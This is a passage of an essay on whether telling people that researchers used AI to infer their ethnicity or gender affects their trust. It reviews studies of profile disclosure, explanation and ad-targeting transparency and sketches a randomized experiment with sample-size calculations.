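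> We wanted to know whether Hispanic nurses write about burnout on X more often than other nurses do. In March, we used an AI model [name and version] to guess from public posts which of 10,000 nurses were Hispanic. We did not ask these nurses first. We tested the model on 600 nurses who had told us their ethnicity. The results suggest that about 18 of every 100 nurses it labelled Hispanic were not. It missed 20 of every 100 Hispanic nurses. It did worse for nurses who are both Black and Hispanic, so we report nothing about them separately. The company that runs the model received the text of the posts, without usernames, and deleted it after 30 days. We saved no label beside any account. We kept only totals, deleted our copy of the posts in June and quote nobody. We can't remove you from these totals because we no longer know who is in them. You can opt out of next year's study by entering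 your username at [address] by [date]. You can send questions or complaints to [contact].

The opt-out list would itself be a list of nurses' accounts, so the team should use it only to exclude people and then delete it.

Nightheron would learn from this statement that the software performs poorly on people like him. That would be a good reason to trust the study less, and he might well do so.

### What happens when people see their own profiles

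Among large platforms, Facebook came closest to such a disclosure, with two pages that listed the interests and categories it had inferred for each user. In *Making sense of algorithmic profiling*, Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2021) asked 292 US Facebook users to open these pages and describe their reactions. The pages were at least seven steps from the home screen. Only 21% of participants had visited the interests page before, and 13% the categories page.

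Many participants were unimpressed by what they found. They were only mildly surprised by wrong inferences and were more worried by correct ones. Some had assumed that Facebook knew everything about them, and were surprised at how crude their profiles were. Disclosing high error rates could therefore reassure some people that the software is less accurate than they feared. But that reassurance would disappear as the software improved.

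The survey had no comparison group that hadn't seen the pages, so it can't show whether seeing them changed anyone's trust in Facebook. It does show that a disclosure can't change trust much if few people find it.

People also struggle to work out where an inference came from. In *I Have a Narrow Thought Process* (Rader, Hautea and Munasinghe, 2020), participants saw the kinds of inferences that platforms such as Facebook and Google make about their users, and tried to explain them by what they remembered doing on the platform. They often attributed inferences that seemed implausible to a family member, old data or something that would fit anyone of similar demographics. Showing people an inference without the evidence behind it may therefore mislead them about how the software works and which posts to delete if they object.

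For *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) extracted working AI models from the Instagram and TikTok apps and let 21 adults try them on their own faces. TikTok's model estimated age and gender from the camera image, expressing gender as a probability of being a boy. Instagram's model scored each picture for more than 500 concepts.

Participants disliked that TikTok used a model to analyse camera images without telling them, which felt non-consensual. They found Instagram's long list overwhelming and could not see what it was for. The researchers could not explain this, because they did not know what either app used the results for. All 21 participants were interested in more transparency, but they disagreed about what the apps should reveal. Of the 17 who answered a later survey, eight said they had changed their behaviour.

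West and colleagues recruited a small, unusual sample through a university's mailing list, and 12 of the 21 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate. But the participants asked for more information just after some information had made them more uneasy, which shows why wanting transparency is poor evidence that transparency builds trust.

*The Neighborhood* (Yu, Simón and Wilson, 2026), the largest recent study in this group, had people use a simulated social network for at least five minutes, where all the other users were bots. The researchers then told participants that an LLM could infer personal traits from their activity, and offered to show them the results. Across two rounds, 44 of 270 people (about one in six) declined, although there was no penalty for declining and the researchers promised not to share the predictions without permission.

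GPT-4o wrote 218 reports covering age, gender, region and personality, but not ethnicity. It was right about gender for 78% of people and about age group for 43%. Correct guesses impressed some participants and "freaked out" others. Some participants who received wrong guesses had expected this because they had put false details in their profiles. Afterwards, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online.

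Yu and colleagues wanted this result, since they built the simulation to teach people about profiling. For a team that hopes disclosure will reassure people, the result is a warning. But the study had no control group or measure of trust, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later became more careful.

### Experiments on explanation and trust

Two sets of experiments did vary what people were told. Neither was about researchers who infer gender or ethnicity.

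Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied 103 people taking an online course in which students graded one another's essays. Software then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned each student one of three explanations of their grade. The shortest was one sentence saying that the grade came from their peers. The middle one described the adjustment and its purpose. The longest added the original grades and showed how the software had changed them.

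Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The measure of trust was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Explanation | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| How the software adjusted the grade | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

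With the shortest explanation, disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others did. The gap vanished with the medium-length explanation and came back with the longest. Kizilcec concludes that people need some transparency, but not too much.

The published statistics imply that most of these averages come from only about 15 to 20 students each, so the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 could be due to chance. Across all students, the explanation made no significant difference, but an experiment this small would reliably detect only large effects. The middle explanation also gave students good news, that the software had made their grades fairer, so the result may not apply to telling people that most of their group's labels are wrong.

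The experiment is still useful for thinking about labels, because a misgendered user, like a student with a disappointing grade, has received a result they think is wrong. If the pattern holds, a disclosure would matter most to people who are mislabeled and make little difference to the rest.

The experiments closest to demographic inference are about advertising. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) first asked which uses of personal data people find acceptable. People objected more to advertisements based on what a company had inferred about them than to those based on what they had told it. They also objected more when the data came from other websites.

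The researchers then told people how an advertisement was targeted and measured their interest in it. According to The Intercept, people were 17% less interested in buying when told that the advertisement was based on "information that we inferred about you" than when told that it was based on information they had provided, or when told nothing. In a related experiment with 449 people, those who learned that the company had tracked them across websites were about 24% less interested in buying or visiting the advertiser.

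Advertisements also did better with disclosure than without it when people trusted the website and found the disclosed practice acceptable. Kim and colleagues confirmed this in field experiments on a loyalty programme's website. A university's good name may not have the same effect when it discloses inference, because the reported benefit is for acceptable practices and people found inference less acceptable.

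These experiments measured interest in buying a product, not trust in a researcher, and people may forgive inference more readily in a health study than in an advertisement. Yet they are the most relevant of the group because they varied whether people learned that information about them was inferred. Their results are evidence against the hope expressed in the #MeToo study.

Earlier research summarised by West and colleagues is also mixed. Liao and colleagues found that telling people how and why an AI system collects their data could increase trust. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that people agreed less with a selection of posts once they knew an AI had chosen it. Asthana and colleagues found that people were least comfortable with the collection of data about protected attributes such as race. This suggests that findings about grades or shopping may be too optimistic when applied to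 racial labels.

### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because of what people knew beforehand. The students in Kizilcec's experiment all knew that their peers had graded them, so an explanation could only add detail. Many people in the advertising experiments probably learned about a practice for the first time.

Studies can correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether disclosure reduces distrust, depending on what they compare it with. Suppose 1,000 users rate their trust in a research team from 0 to 10. The 300 who already know that the team infers ethnicity give it a 5, and the 700 who don't know give it a 7, for an average of 6.4. A bare notice of the inference lowers the 700 users' rating to 5 as well. Full disclosure, which adds a good explanation of the method, raises everyone's rating from 5 to 5.5. It therefore lowers average trust by 0.9 points compared with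 silence, but raises it by 0.5 points compared with a bare notice.

If a team stayed silent because of the first result, it would keep the extra trust only as long as people didn't find out what it does, for example from a journalist or a leak. European law may require the team to tell them anyway.

It also matters whose trust a study measures. Academic papers are read mostly by other researchers, who want to know whether to believe the findings and may trust a paper more for admitting a precision of 20.0%. An Asian user who took part in #MeToo might trust the researchers less after reading the same number, because it means they published conclusions about Asian users based mostly on other people. A disclosure that appears only in the paper can increase other researchers' trust without ever reaching the users who were studied.

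The team can try to reach the people it labelled by posting a short statement under the hashtag it studied, asking associations or community groups to circulate it, and putting it on a page that a search for the study will find. Even then, most of those people will probably miss it, so the team shouldn't describe them as informed.

Trust can also rise when it shouldn't. The phrase "reasonably sure" would probably reassure more people than "wrong for about 80 of every 100 people labelled Asian", though it is less accurate. An opt-out button may make people feel safer even if it is so hard to find that nobody uses it. Judging disclosures only by how much trust they produce would therefore encourage teams to write vague ones.

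A better goal is for trust to depend on how good the project is. People who read an honest disclosure should trust accurate software more than inaccurate software, and a team that deletes its labels more than one that keeps them. If a disclosure raises trust equally in every case, it promotes the project without helping people judge it.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here told people that researchers had inferred their gender or ethnicity and then compared different disclosures. Such an experiment would not be hard to run.

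The team would recruit people with public social media accounts who agree to report their ethnicity and let software infer it. Everyone would be told about the inference and shown their own label, so that the experiment measures the effect of the explanation rather than the shock of finding out. The team would then randomly assign participants to one of four versions of the disclosure, each adding to the one before.

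| Version | What participants read |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Software inferred your ethnicity, and this is why |
| 2 | The same, plus the evidence it used and how it works |
| 3 | The same, plus how often it is wrong for each group |
| 4 | The same, plus a button that removes your label before the team counts it |

People in the first three groups would keep the ordinary right to withdraw, which the consent form would explain. The fourth version would test whether an easy, prominent way to withdraw makes a difference.

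The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. With d at 0.2, this gives 2 × 2.8² / 0.04, or about 392 people per group and 1,568 in all. On Kizilcec's scale from 0 to 6, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 0.23 points. An effect smaller than that would hardly justify calling disclosure a remedy for distrust.

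A fifth group should read a copy of the third version based on a less accurate program, with that program's real error rates. This would show whether people trust findings less when the software is worse, as they should. Adding this group brings the total to 1,960 people. Because there are four planned comparisons, the team should also test each at a significance level of 1.25% instead of 5%, which raises the number needed to about 558 people per group, or 2,790 in all.

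These numbers are enough to study averages across all participants, but too small to study the people the software mislabels. If it mislabels 10% of participants, a group of 392 includes only about 39 mislabeled people, and the experiment could reliably detect differences among them only of about 0.63 standard deviations or larger. The team should therefore recruit extra people from groups the software often mislabels, such as Black Hispanic users, and report their answers separately.

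The questionnaire should ask separately whether people trust the team, whether they accept the inference, and whether they believe a particular finding based on the labels, because someone could reasonably believe the finding and still object to the inference. A short quiz should check whether participants understood the error rates, since people who skipped the numbers can't react to them.

People's behavior is better evidence of distrust than their stated opinions. The team could record how many people press the removal button and, two weeks later, ask everyone for permission to use their label in another study. It should also count people who decline to take part after hearing about the inference, because leaving them out will make every version of the disclosure look better than it is.

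The team should decide in advance what would count as success. Suppose disclosing the error rates lowers trust in the less accurate program's findings and leaves trust in the accurate program's findings unchanged. The disclosure would have succeeded in helping participants tell the better program from the worse one, even though average trust would fall. A team that wanted only to reassure people would call the same result a failure.
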